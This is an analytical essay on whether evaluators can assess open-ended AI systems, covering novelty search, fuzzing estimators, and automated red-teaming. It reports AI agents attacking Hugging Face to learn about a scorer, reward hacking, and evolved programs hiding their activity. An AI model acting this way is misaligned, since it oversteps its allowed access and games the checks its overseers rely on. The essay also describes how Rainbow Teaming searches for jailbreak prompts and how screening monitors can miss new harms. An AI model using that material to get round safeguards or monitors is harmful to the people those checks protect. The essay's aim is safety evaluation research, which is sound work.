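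The most successful method in *NoveltyBench* was to keep all earlier answers in the conversation and ask for a different one each time. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro then gave answers about as varied as those of the eight people. The earlier answers act as a small archive, much as in a novelty search, but nothing measures how far a new answer is from them or rewards that distance. The test stopped after eight answers, so it doesn't show how long the variety would last.

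This result favours the view that the problem is special to open-ended systems. A chatbot on its own explores poorly. *PRISM* (2026) describes how repeated samples from such a model follow the same paths, which makes rare but better outputs harder to find. The model's range widened most when the procedure around it included a record of its earlier outputs and an instruction to avoid repeating them.

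### Variety from the prompts

All these studies hold the prompt fixed, but a chatbot's users do not. The total variety of a model's answers has two parts:

H(Y) = H(Y | X) + I(X; Y).

H(Y), the entropy of the answers, is the average loss, in bits, of an observer who knows every probability but has not seen the prompt. H(Y | X) is the observer's average loss after seeing the prompt. The difference, I(X; Y), is the part of the variety that comes from the prompts.

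Suppose users send 1,024 different prompts equally often, the model has two equally likely answers to each, and no two prompts share an answer. The uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit for someone who knows the prompt and 11 bits for someone who doesn't, because there are 2,048 equally likely answers across all the prompts. The model looks extremely repetitive in a test that repeats one prompt, even though it produces thousands of different answers over a day.

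The studies of repetition measure how much answers to the same question vary. Jiang and colleagues' comparison with unrelated questions was a weak baseline for repetition, but it gives a rough idea of how much variety comes from asking different questions. Answers to the same question typically had a similarity above 0.8, while answers to different questions had almost nothing in common. Most of the variety in a chatbot's output therefore probably comes from what its users ask.

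Long tasks also add variety. An agent that chooses between two equally likely actions at each of 40 steps has about a trillion possible courses of action. Many of these would differ only trivially, but each web page or error message that a tool returns also acts as a new prompt that no user chose. So a model can be repetitive at each step and still reach a situation that no evaluator has tested.

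### Predicting performance on unfamiliar questions

If most of the variety comes from the questions, an evaluator needs to know how far results on tested questions apply to new ones. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six self-driving systems that all succeed on 62.5 percent of journeys. One does worse as roads become more winding and another as fog thickens, while two others have no simple pattern of failure. A passenger can avoid travelling in thick fog, so a system with a clear pattern of failure may be safer to use than one with the same success rate and no pattern.

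Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, looked for such patterns in language models. They defined 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field, or understanding what another person believes. They had a language model rate 16,108 test questions on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales would probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is too low.

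The team then trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models. Each predictor estimated its model's chance of success on a question from the demand scores and how easy the answer was to guess. The team compared these predictors with two other kinds, one that used embeddings of the question's words and one that was a fine-tuned language model. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, so random guessing would score 0.5.

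| Questions to predict | Demand scores | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Embeddings were useless on unseen benchmarks, which suggests that a question's resemblance to tested questions is a poor guide to whether a model will answer it correctly. The demand scores predicted success better, but they did worse for reasoning models. On unseen benchmarks, their predictions scored 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the most capable model in the study. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail, and that shortage is likely to be worse for today's models.

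This method could help with a beekeeper's question about mite treatments even if no tester had thought of beekeeping. If the question requires about as much chemistry and reasoning as questions the chatbot has already answered, the evaluator can estimate the chance of a wrong answer. But the scales measure whether a model can do something, so OpenAI could not have used them to predict that its agents would attack Hugging Face. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding scales for propensities that matter for safety, which are different from capabilities and probably harder to measure.

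### Mathematics that nobody knew

Recent results in mathematics are strong evidence that language models do more than recombine what people have already written, although their repeated metaphors might suggest otherwise. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests models on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, picked them for interest and difficulty from 652 open problems. To score, a model has to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

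Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, gives each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra, one of the first five systems, scored 3 percent, or two problems. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, counting those solved without AI. No model that Epoch AI had evaluated had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, and all the solutions appeared after that, so a model is unlikely to have memorised a published proof.

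Epoch AI also keeps a collection of unsolved research problems. A solution counts in the headline results only after an automatic verifier accepts it and a mathematician confirms it. The first problem that an AI system solved was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to settle it and failed. Brian plans to write up the solution for publication, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) also cites AI work on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI treats such results as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics.

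One correct proof of an open conjecture is enough to show that a general-purpose model can produce something no expert knew, so a low score doesn't weaken this evidence. Outputs in a uniform style can also include something new. Fifty attempts at a proof might begin with the same sentence, use the same headings and have very similar embeddings, yet one of them might contain the missing idea.

Even so, the proofs are among the easiest new artifacts to assess. People chose the conjectures, and Lean can check an unforeseen proof as reliably as a familiar one, provided the formal statement matches the original problem. If outputs were sorted by harm, all such proofs would probably belong to one kind, so they would not lower coverage. New methods of breaking into computer systems would lower it, and there is no equivalent of Lean for deciding whether a new plan of action is harmless.

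### How much of the problem is shared?

Ordinary language models mostly repeat themselves when they get the same prompt many times with no memory of earlier answers. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that their outputs vary as widely as those of open-ended systems under all conditions. The view that all general-purpose AI shares unassessable novelty is better supported when people bring new questions or an agent works through a long task with tools. A general-purpose model can then produce content that is new to everyone without being rewarded for novelty.

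The source of the variety also affects what an evaluator can do about it. A chatbot's developer can monitor incoming questions and notice when people begin to ask about beekeeping, perhaps before many have received bad advice. Monitoring requests works less well for an agent, because much of what it responds to comes from websites, tools and other agents. In a program-evolving system, new material can come from the archive without any change in users' requests, so monitoring them would give no warning.

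## What does searching for novelty do to test coverage?

A novelty search compares each candidate with its archive, and any effect on coverage has to come from that comparison. Lehman and Stanley (2011) describe the standard method in *Abandoning Objectives* and test it on simulated robots. They wanted to know whether a search could reach a goal without any reward for getting closer to it, and were not studying safety.

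### How a novelty search works

The designer first decides which measurements describe a behaviour. In one of the experiments, a small neural network steers a robot through a maze for a fixed time, and the only measurement is the point where the robot ends up. Two robots that take different routes to the same corner therefore count as behaving identically.

The search runs each candidate, records the measurements and computes a novelty score, which is the candidate's average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

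ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i from 1 to k.

Here x is the candidate's behaviour, μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour in the archive and the current population, and dist is a measure of difference that the designer chooses. For the maze, dist is the squared distance between end points. If k is 3 and the three nearest end points are 2, 3 and 4 units away, the score is (4 + 9 + 16)/3, or about 9.7. If more robots then finish near that spot, and the three nearest end points are each 1 unit away, an identical robot scores 1.

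The highest-scoring candidates become parents, and their offspring inherit their networks with small random changes. Any candidate that scores above a threshold also enters the archive. Then the cycle repeats. The experimenters check whether a robot has reached the goal only to know when to stop.

Nobody knows beforehand which change to a network would lead to an empty region, so the search cannot be directed there. It can only vary the candidates that were unusual and test whether the results are unusual too.

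Both mazes in the main experiment have dead ends that run close to the goal. A conventional search rewards robots for finishing near the goal, so it tends to get stuck in these dead ends. Lehman and Stanley used the same evolutionary program each time and changed only the rule for choosing parents.

| Runs that reached the goal | Chosen for novelty | Chosen for closeness to the goal | Chosen at random |
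|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze without two outer walls | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | |

On the medium maze, novelty search reached the goal in an average of 18,274 evaluations, compared with 56,334 for the conventional search. It also found simpler networks, with an average of about 25 connections versus 67 for the conventional search, so rewarding novelty doesn't always lead to more complicated artifacts. For the conventional search on the hard maze, the paper gives three successes in one passage and four in another, but this discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison.

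Novelty search keeps unusual candidates even if they are useless. *Quality-diversity search* also takes quality into account. In one version, MAP-Elites (Mouret and Clune, 2015), the designer divides the space of behaviours into a grid before the search begins. For walking robots, each cell might represent a combination of height and weight, with speed as the measure of quality. The program alters a robot from a filled cell, tests the result and works out which cell it belongs to. It keeps the new robot if that cell is empty or holds a slower one. The search ends with the fastest robot found for each combination. An evaluator can list the cells in advance and plan a test for each, but a faster robot may later replace the one tested, and it may walk in a completely different way. Height and weight may also have little to do with the harm a robot can cause.

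### Why a sample stops being representative

In the earlier Good–Turing example, 20 kinds of output appeared only once in 1,000 tests, which gave an estimated 2 percent chance that the next output would be of an unseen kind. That estimate is roughly right for a chatbot with fixed weights and a steady mix of users, but not for a search that keeps only kinds missing from its archive. Every artifact such a search keeps is of a new kind, so the true figure is 100 percent.

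The risk of harm from unseen kinds of output grows in proportion to their share of the total. If one new kind in 1,000 is harmful, 20 of every million chatbot outputs are both harmful and of an unseen kind, compared with 1,000 of every million artifacts the search keeps. The chatbot may also give harmful replies of familiar kinds, but the evaluator has tested those kinds.

This calculation assumes that new kinds are equally dangerous in both systems, which may not be true. Many programs that a novelty search finds might be new only because they fail in unusual ways, and a program that crashes immediately can do little damage. But the search might also reach areas that the developer's safety training never covered. If its new kinds were a tenth as dangerous as the chatbot's, the harm from unseen kinds would be five times as high instead of fifty, and if they were ten times as dangerous, it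 would be 500 times as high.

The calculation also leaves out everything the search discards. An operator could build a crude novelty search by discarding every chatbot reply of a familiar kind. At first, the operator would have to generate about 50 replies to keep one. This filter would concentrate the replies of unseen kinds, so anyone who used a kept reply would face 50 times the risk from them, but the number of harmful replies per thousand generated would stay the same. The search would also slow down as the archive grew, because a fixed source produces fewer and fewer unseen kinds.

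Besides filtering candidates, a real novelty search produces new ones from those it keeps. The results from the hard maze suggest that this can make a large difference. All three versions of the program altered networks in the same way, but the version that chose parents at random reached the goal in a tenth of the runs, while the one that chose them for novelty reached it in nearly all. However, the experiment didn't measure coverage, because it recorded how often robots reached one place rather than how many kinds of behaviour they showed.

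### When novelty search improves coverage

The conclusion reverses if the number of kinds is limited and somebody examines every artifact. If a system can produce exactly 100 kinds, all equally likely, random sampling needs about 519 draws on average to show every kind at least once. The first 50 kinds take about 69 of those draws, while the last kind alone takes 100, because each draw has a 1 in 100 chance of producing it. A perfect novelty search never repeats a kind, so it shows all of them in 100 artifacts.

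| Artifacts examined | Kinds seen, random sampling | Chance that the next is new | Kinds seen, perfect novelty search | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 82% | 20 | 100% |
| 50 | 39 | 61% | 50 | 100% |
| 100 | 63 | 37% | 100 | 0% |
| 519 | 99 | 0.5% | 100 | 0% |

An evaluator who stops after 50 artifacts from the novelty search has seen more kinds than one who stops after 50 random draws. But the search's 51st artifact is certain to be of a new kind, so the evaluator has no evidence about it. After 100 artifacts, the evaluator has seen every kind the search can produce, whereas 100 random draws would still miss about 37 kinds.

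The advantage would be larger if some kinds were rare. A kind that makes up one output in a million takes, on average, a million random draws to appear. But real novelty searches are far from perfect. When Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into 16 squares and let the search distinguish only between robots that ended in different squares, it still took an average of 117,107 evaluations to reach the goal.

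So searching for novelty makes test coverage worse when the supply of new kinds of artifacts never runs out, or when people use artifacts before anyone has looked at them.

Lehman and Stanley argue that in many practical cases the number of possible behaviors is limited. Infinitely many networks could control a two-legged robot, but its body and the laws of physics allow only so many ways of moving. After the search has found a few ways to fall over immediately, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new. The size of the space mattered a great deal in the maze. When the researchers removed two outer walls, robots could easily reach new places by wandering off into empty ground, without learning anything about the maze, and novelty search reached the goal in only 5 percent of runs.

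The robots in that result could be new by the designer's measurements without posing new dangers, as with the growing alphabet of floor tiles. If the ground outside were flat and empty, an evaluator could treat all the robots that wandered off as a single kind and cover them with a few tests.

A limited space can still be too large to exhaust. If a search produces a million artifacts a year and ten billion kinds are possible, it could keep producing new kinds for 10,000 years. A search over programs or scientific hypotheses is probably more like this than like a search of an enclosed maze, because it's hard to say what would limit the possibilities.

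Sheth and colleagues suggest that designers keep the search within a certain distance of behaviours already known to be safe, or limit how much each artifact may differ from the one before. If designers limit only the size of each step, a hundred small changes in the same direction could still take the search far from anything an evaluator has tested. Limiting the distance from tested behaviour prevents this drift, but also rules out many of the discoveries that people build such systems to make.

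Lehman and Stanley repeated the hard maze with an archive that held only 250 entries and dropped the oldest to make room for new ones. The search reached the goal in all 40 runs and was not significantly slower. Once an entry is dropped, a similar behaviour can score as new again, so a search with a limited archive may return to behaviours it has already found. Its coverage therefore need not fall as far as the fifty-fold example suggests.

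Whether anyone examines an artifact before people use it depends on how the operator runs the system. Ecoffet and colleagues expected in 2020 that most open-ended searches would take place in simulation, because running them in the real world was too expensive. In simulation, an evaluator can examine an agent before it acts in the real world, though the agent may still fail there because of conditions the simulation left out. Testing an artifact in the real world can itself cause harm, as when a robot hits a wall during a test. To test whether a search can avoid such harm, Ecoffet and colleagues propose requiring it to discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that hits a wall.

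The number of artifacts can also make inspection impractical. Sheth and colleagues note that FunSearch needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins. Inspecting the result of each iteration for one minute would take a person about eight years of full-time work. Checking every result would hardly be necessary if the programs ran in isolation and only the final one were used, but it would matter much more for a system that acted on each result during the search.

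### The same problem in software testing

Software testers have studied how adaptive search affects estimates of unseen behaviour. *Fuzzing* finds faults in a program by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A *blackbox* fuzzer generates these inputs without looking at what happens inside the program. A *greybox* fuzzer records which parts of the code each input runs, saves the inputs that reach new parts, and alters them to produce more. The saved inputs work much like the archive in a novelty search.

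However long a fuzzer runs without finding an error, the next input might still reveal one. The probability that it will is the *residual risk*. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, proposed estimating such quantities with methods ecologists use to judge how many species a survey has missed. Each part of the program counts as a species and each input as one observation. He found the estimates were good even for AFL, a popular greybox fuzzer.

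Three years later, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) came to a less hopeful conclusion in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. They explain that testers cannot estimate a greybox fuzzer's residual risk directly, and recommend instead estimating the probability that the next input will reach new code, which they argue is an excellent upper bound on the risk. They then examined whether estimators designed for blackbox fuzzers would estimate this probability correctly for a running greybox fuzzer.

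The estimates were systematically and substantially too low. An engineer who stopped testing when the estimated risk fell below the permitted level might need to test for "orders of magnitude longer" before the actual risk fell that low. If it took 100 times as long, a program that seemed safe enough after one day of fuzzing would need more than three months.

Böhme and colleagues call the cause *adaptive bias*. The chance of finding a particular error rises during the search because the fuzzer builds on what it has already found. For example, a program might crash only if the input is "hive", and check the letters one at a time, stopping at the first wrong one. A blackbox fuzzer that tries four random characters, each with 256 possible values, has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of causing the crash with any given input.

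A greybox fuzzer might start from "xxxx" and change one randomly chosen character each time. Each change has a one in 1,024 chance of putting an "h" in the right place. When that happens, the program runs a line of code that no earlier input had reached, so the fuzzer saves "hxxx" and alters that instead. Each letter takes 1,024 attempts on average, so the whole word takes about 4,100. The chance that the next input will cause the crash is zero at first, because a single change cannot turn "xxxx" into "hive", but it rises to one in 1,024 once the fuzzer has saved "hivx".

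The Good–Turing estimate is too low in this example because a rare kind quickly becomes common. Once the fuzzer has saved "hxxx", about three quarters of its next inputs also begin with "h" and run the same new line. Soon every line reached so far has been reached by more than one input, so the estimate is zero, but the true chance of reaching new code with the next input is still one in 1,024. For the blackbox fuzzer, an estimate of zero would be nearly right, because its chance of getting the first two letters right at once is only one in 65,536.

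A system that evolves programs could mislead its evaluator in the same way. If it finds one program that hides its activity and then produces many variations of it, hidden activity is no longer rare in the data. The number of kinds seen exactly once falls, and the evaluator concludes that little remains to be discovered, even though the system may have just found a good starting point for new discoveries. The novelty score partly counteracts this because it gives little credit for close copies.

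Böhme and colleagues introduced two new classes of estimators that account for adaptive bias, and reported that an engineer could use them to decide with confidence when to stop testing. Liyanage (2021), in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing*, set out to develop a wider set of corrections because existing methods gave no unbiased estimate for greybox fuzzing.

Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* that adaptive bias still prevents accurate estimates of how much of a program a fuzzer could ever reach. They examined a recent hypothesis that the bias is smallest when as many kinds have appeared exactly once as exactly twice. Earlier researchers had found this hard to test rigorously because nobody knows the true maximum for most programs. Evaluators of open-ended AI would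 have the same difficulty checking a correction for the bias, since nobody knows how many kinds of artifact such a system could produce.

Estimators can also overestimate the residual risk if they ignore connections between parts of a program, as Lee and Böhme point out in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*. For example, one input might open a menu that no earlier input had used, and so run 20 lines of code that always run together. A tester who counts each line separately records 20 discoveries instead of one. After 1,000 inputs, that would raise the estimated chance of a new discovery from 0.1 percent to 2 percent. An evaluator who sorts artifacts too finely could make the same mistake with a novelty search.

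The evidence from fuzzing supports only part of the case against open-ended AI. It shows that adaptive search can make a standard estimate badly wrong, even when the estimate works well for a fixed source. But a fuzzer tests an unchanging program with a limited amount of code. The more it explores, the more of that program the testers have covered, so coverage does not fall as people fear it would in an endless search.

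Adaptive bias may affect chatbots too. People who keep rewording a forbidden request until it works are doing by hand what a greybox fuzzer does automatically, so a sampling estimate that is roughly right for ordinary conversations may be too low for theirs.

### Does a fixed goal make a system predictable?

Another argument that unassessable novelty is special to open-ended AI starts from a contrast that Sheth and colleagues draw. They say that a known reward makes an agent roughly predictable, whereas an open-ended system has no such objective, and a reward for novelty encourages its behaviours to diverge.

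An evaluator of Deep Blue needed to know only that it would play to win, because it could make only legal moves and an unexpected move in chess hurts nobody. In most other settings, an evaluator also needs to know how the system will reach its goal.

Reward hacking shows that people who know a system's fixed objective can predict a high score, but not whether the system will achieve it safely. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward for each bit of dirt it collects, and that might learn to puncture its own bag so it can collect the same dirt forever. Anyone who knew the reward could predict that the robot would collect a lot of dirt, but they might also expect a clean floor. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn about a scorer were also working toward a fixed objective. Sheth and colleagues list reward hacking among the typical failures of systems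 that are not open-ended.

Knowing the objective does not always help to predict even the score. In the hard maze, the conventional search rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, but in at least 36 of 40 runs it failed to produce one that reached it. The search that ignored the goal produced a robot that reached it in all but one run.

Still, a system with a fixed objective tends to repeat itself, which can also make it easier to test. Lehman and Stanley plotted where robots ended up in a maze during typical runs. Under the conventional search, many end points were crowded around dead ends, while under novelty search they were spread more evenly through the maze. An evaluator who watched a few hundred robots from the conventional search would have seen what most of the later ones would do, even if the evaluator hadn't foreseen that they would get stuck.

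Similarly, once the vacuum cleaner had learned to puncture its bag, it would probably keep doing so, and a test that checked the floor as well as the dirt counter would reveal the problem. A novelty search that had found the same trick would get little credit for repeating it. It might next empty a flowerpot onto the carpet, and then try something else. So the special view is right that a fixed objective often makes advance assessment easier, but much of the benefit comes from repetition rather than from being able to predict behaviour from the objective.

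The benefit is also smaller if the developer keeps changing the reward. After the bag incident, the developer might add a penalty for damaging the robot, and further training might lead the robot to tip dirt out of a bin instead. Each correction can produce a new way of cheating, and the old test results no longer apply. This is less of a problem than a search that moves on after every success, but a reward-trained system can still be less repetitive than a single test would suggest.

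### Steering by indirect incentives

Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how designers influence an open-ended search. They distinguish what the designer wants from the *explicit incentives* the designer builds into the search. In ordinary machine learning, the two usually match fairly closely. For example, a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentives are more like a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something valuable.

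Their main example is biological evolution. Its explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, not to be intelligent, yet it eventually produced human beings. People developed desires, such as those for food and sex, that helped their ancestors reproduce but don't always do so now. Birth control, for example, lets people satisfy their desire for sex without reproducing. Somebody who knew only the incentive would have had little chance of predicting either human intelligence or the contraceptive pill.

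Ecoffet and colleagues see some good in this gap. They argue that much of what people value, including art and justice, exists because humans can do more than maximise their number of descendants. An agent that departed from the incentives of its search might therefore turn out better than its designer planned. But a good surprise is about as hard to assess in advance as a bad one, because in both cases the incentives did not reliably predict the result.

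They conclude that safety may be harder to ensure in open-ended search than in ordinary machine learning, because the designer's role is more like regulating an economy than designing a product. Their conclusion seems right if open-ended search is compared with a classifier rewarded for accuracy, but it is less clear if the comparison is with a general-purpose model. Developers train such a model to predict text and then to please human raters, although they want a helpful assistant whose answers are true and safe. Those incentives are also indirect and can have unintended effects, much as narrow training did in the case of emergent misalignment. The incentives in open-ended search may be even more indirect, but that would be a difference of degree.

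Results shaped by indirect incentives may also still be partly predictable. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that open-ended searches may contain higher-level regularities that people could predict and use. Animal breeding offers some support for this, because breeders can reliably steer some products of evolution. For example, they produced tame foxes in about 30 generations. Other interventions in nature went badly wrong. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Tameness may have been much easier to control because breeders selected for it, while the toads' effects depended on a whole ecosystem.

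The hard maze also had a regularity of this kind. Novelty search reached the goal in 39 of 40 independent runs, although nothing rewarded it for doing so. An evaluator could have been confident that a run would eventually reach the goal, but much less confident about when. The successful runs took 35,109 evaluations on average, with a standard deviation of 30,236, so some must have been several times as long as others. However, the maze was small and enclosed, and a search over computer programs might have no destination that nearly every run reaches.

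Ecoffet and colleagues propose an experiment that could show how far such regularities extend. Researchers would run an open-ended search for a fixed period, copy it several times, let each copy continue with different random choices, and measure how far the copies diverged. For a safety assessment, they would have to compare kinds of harm rather than individual artifacts. If 18 of 20 copies produced, within a week, a program that opened network connections, an evaluator could expect the same of another copy, even without knowing what the program would look like. If each copy produced a different kind of dangerous program, studying one would do little to prepare the evaluator for the next.

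## Can evaluators use the same search to keep up?

Novelty search improves test coverage when somebody examines everything it finds before people use it. Evaluators could therefore use it to look for a system's unfamiliar failures before users encounter them. The effect of novelty-seeking on coverage would then depend partly on who does it. In *Position*, Sheth and colleagues call this use of novelty search an important positive case, but say the same mechanisms can produce failures that are harder to predict once a system has moved beyond what evaluators have tested.

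Two experiments show what evaluators can achieve with this kind of search. Both tested language models that newer ones have since replaced, and neither tested an open-ended system.

### Searching for attacks

*Red-teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) automated it with MAP-Elites, the search that keeps the best candidate in each cell of a grid. The grid crossed ten categories of risk, such as criminal planning, with ten styles of attack, such as role play, and each of its 100 cells held one prompt.

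At each step, the program picks a stored prompt and a target cell, favouring cells whose prompts do not work well yet. A language model rewrites the prompt to suit that cell. If the new wording is too close to the old, the program discards it. Otherwise, the model under test answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The program keeps the prompt that produced the more unsafe answer.

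After 2,000 steps, about 92 percent of the prompts in the grid produced unsafe answers from two of Meta's models, Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, according to GPT-4. The search had therefore found a successful attack for about 92 of the 100 cells. The 92 percent figure is not the rate at which the models fail in ordinary use, because the search selects prompts that work.

The search did better than a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and a version that reworked prompts only within their own cells. In a separate test, which looked for trivia questions that a model would get wrong, the search filled 97 percent of the grid, compared with 90 percent for a version that wrote each question from scratch. Samvelyan and colleagues call this percentage "coverage", but it measures how many of the designers' cells are filled, not how much of a system's future output evaluators have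 tested.

The team also compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR, an automated method that works on one harmful behaviour at a time. Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe text, counted 66 successful prompts from Rainbow Teaming, covering 41 of 100 harmful behaviours, and 14 from PAIR, covering 11. A stricter classifier counted only eight successful prompts from Rainbow Teaming and one from PAIR. Rainbow Teaming did better on both counts, but the number of weaknesses it seemed to have found depended heavily on the classifier.

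The team's attempt to repair a model gives the most useful evidence on whether evaluators can keep up. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, producing 1,500 prompts, and fine-tuned the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the runs. The success rate of the 300 prompts from the other three runs fell from 92 percent to 0.3 percent. But when the team ran a new search against the repaired model, they still found successful prompts for 39 percent of the grid. An evaluator who had only the 300 prompts might have concluded that the problem was almost gone.

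The old prompts were probably a poor test because the search had fitted them to the model as it was before the repair. Prompts also carried over unevenly between models. Those found with Llama 2-chat 7B worked on Mistral 7B 64 percent of the time, but those found with Mistral worked on Llama only 1 percent of the time. A collection of past failures can therefore be a poor test of a system that has changed, so evaluators have to search again.

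### Inventing new tests

A search of this kind covers only what its designers specified. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that they fixed the features of the grid in advance, and suggest that later versions might discover features automatically. If none of the ten risk categories includes agents that organise an attack on an outside company, the search has no cell for that behaviour, and running it for longer will not add one.

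A full grid may contain less variety than it seems to. When the team removed the rule against similar wording, the success rate rose to 99 percent, but the prompts became much more alike. The search was reusing effective prompts in many cells, so an evaluator who counted only the filled cells would have overestimated how many different weaknesses the search had found.

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) does not use a fixed grid. One language model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject", which can be a copy of the same model. The archive of tasks begins with trivial ones, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist receives a random selection of earlier tasks and writes a new one as a short program, with instructions for the subject and a way to score its answers. The scientist then compares the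 new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The subject attempts each remaining task several times. The system records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks in 25 groups, at about ten cents per task. GPT-4o solved a new variant of a well-known logic puzzle with 17 clues, but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in sequence. Few human testers would have expected both results from the same model.

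In a survey, people judged 92.2 percent of the tasks to be clear and valid. The automatic scores mostly agreed with people's judgements of the answers, with an F1 score of 0.86 (1 would be perfect agreement), but they were slightly too generous and less reliable on the hardest tasks. That is a drawback for safety testing, because evaluators most need help with the hardest tasks.

The search was far from finished when it stopped, since about 20 percent of new proposals still counted as interestingly new, compared with an average of about 27 percent over the whole run. These figures describe the scientist's proposals rather than the questions people ask, so they do not show what share of real use the tasks cover.

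Repeated runs with GPT-4o as the scientist produced similar collections of tasks. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced it as the scientist, with GPT-4o still as the subject, the search found 2,873 tasks in 46 groups. Some were in areas that GPT-4o had not explored, such as languages for imaginary species. An evaluator who had only repeated the first search might have concluded that it had found most of the possible tasks, and would have had no sign that these areas were missing.

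Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientist models for this reason. This should help, but probably less than their number suggests, because models from different companies often give similar answers to the same question. A kind of harm that none of them rates as interesting would still go untested.

The study leaves two other questions open. Its main experiments vary the scientist and the subject but not the search method, so they don't show how many of the tasks a simpler method would have found. All the tasks were also single exchanges in text, so inventing more of them would not have shown what 1,200 agents would do with a shared message board. Lu and colleagues recommend using the method alongside existing safety tests.

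### Does it help to keep watching?

An evaluator of an open-ended system can also learn from what the system produces. Such a system is learnable by definition, so an observer who has seen more of its past artifacts predicts any given artifact better. This suggests that an evaluator who keeps watching need not fall further behind, as one who stops learning does. A series of short-term assessments, each based on the latest artifacts, could then replace advance assessment.

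The definition supports only part of this argument. It compares two observers' predictions of the same artifact, and doesn't determine whether the next artifact will be easier to predict than the last. Suppose a machine has a secret code, an endless string of binary digits chosen by coin tosses. At step T it prints the first T digits of the code, followed by the results of T new coin tosses. An observer who has watched until step t knows t digits of the code and has to guess everything else, so the loss is 2T − t bits.

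| Expected loss, in bits | at step 10 | at step 50 | at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer who stopped at step 9 | 11 | 91 | 191 |
| Observer who has seen every earlier step | 11 | 51 | 101 |

The machine is both novel and learnable. At step 100, the observer who kept watching has a loss of 101 bits, compared with 191 for one who stopped. But the loss of the observer who kept watching has still risen from 11 bits. Learnability guarantees that an updating evaluator does better than a frozen one, but not that the updating evaluator keeps up.

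Like novelty, learnability does not measure harm. Predicting the full text of a program might take thousands of bits, and whether the program hides its activity hardly affects that total. An evaluator could therefore get better at predicting programs every month while getting worse at telling whether they hide their activity. Scoring only predictions of harm might not solve this, because a system that is learnable when the loss counts every character may not be when it counts only harm.

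Researchers could test this by giving one group of evaluators a month of a system's artifacts and another group six months, then asking both to predict which of the next 100 programs would be harmful. If the second group did no better, they would have learned nothing useful about safety from the extra five months. Hughes and colleagues similarly propose measuring open-endedness by how well people can predict a system.

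In the game of Go, a research team used an adversarial search to find strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn. Hughes and colleagues conclude that novelty and learnability give "no guarantee of coverage", meaning that an open-ended system may not explore the whole of a problem. An observer could have studied every policy from training without discovering the weakness these strategies exploited, because the system had not found it. The adversarial search did find it, which is a reason for evaluators to run their own searches as well as observe the system.

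Evaluators also have to learn about a system's output as fast as the system produces it. If a system adds 150 programs a day and an evaluator can study 100, the evaluator will be about four months behind after a year and eight months behind after two. The evaluator could keep up by skipping a third of the programs, but would then miss anything that appeared only in those.

In *Position*, Sheth and colleagues suggest a hierarchy in which lightweight monitors screen every artifact and pass suspicious ones to more capable, resource-intensive supervisors. This saves time, but the lightweight monitors have to recognise unfamiliar kinds of harm, which is where filters are likely to be weakest. The operator could instead slow the system to the evaluator's pace. Sheth and colleagues argue that speed, novelty and safety always trade off against one another. They do in this example, where the evaluator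 can keep up with 100 programs a day, but the operator loses a third of the output.

Finally, watching helps only if the evaluator can safely learn from mistakes. Hughes and colleagues write that some safety problems may be impossible to predict but solvable once they appear, and they want systems whose safety improves with each failure. That is reasonable for a program that crashes on an isolated machine, but much less so for Sheth and colleagues' example of a system that makes scientific discoveries, one of which might enable a dangerous biological agent. An updating evaluator would add that discovery to the list of tested kinds only after the system had made it.

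### Oversight that evolves with the system

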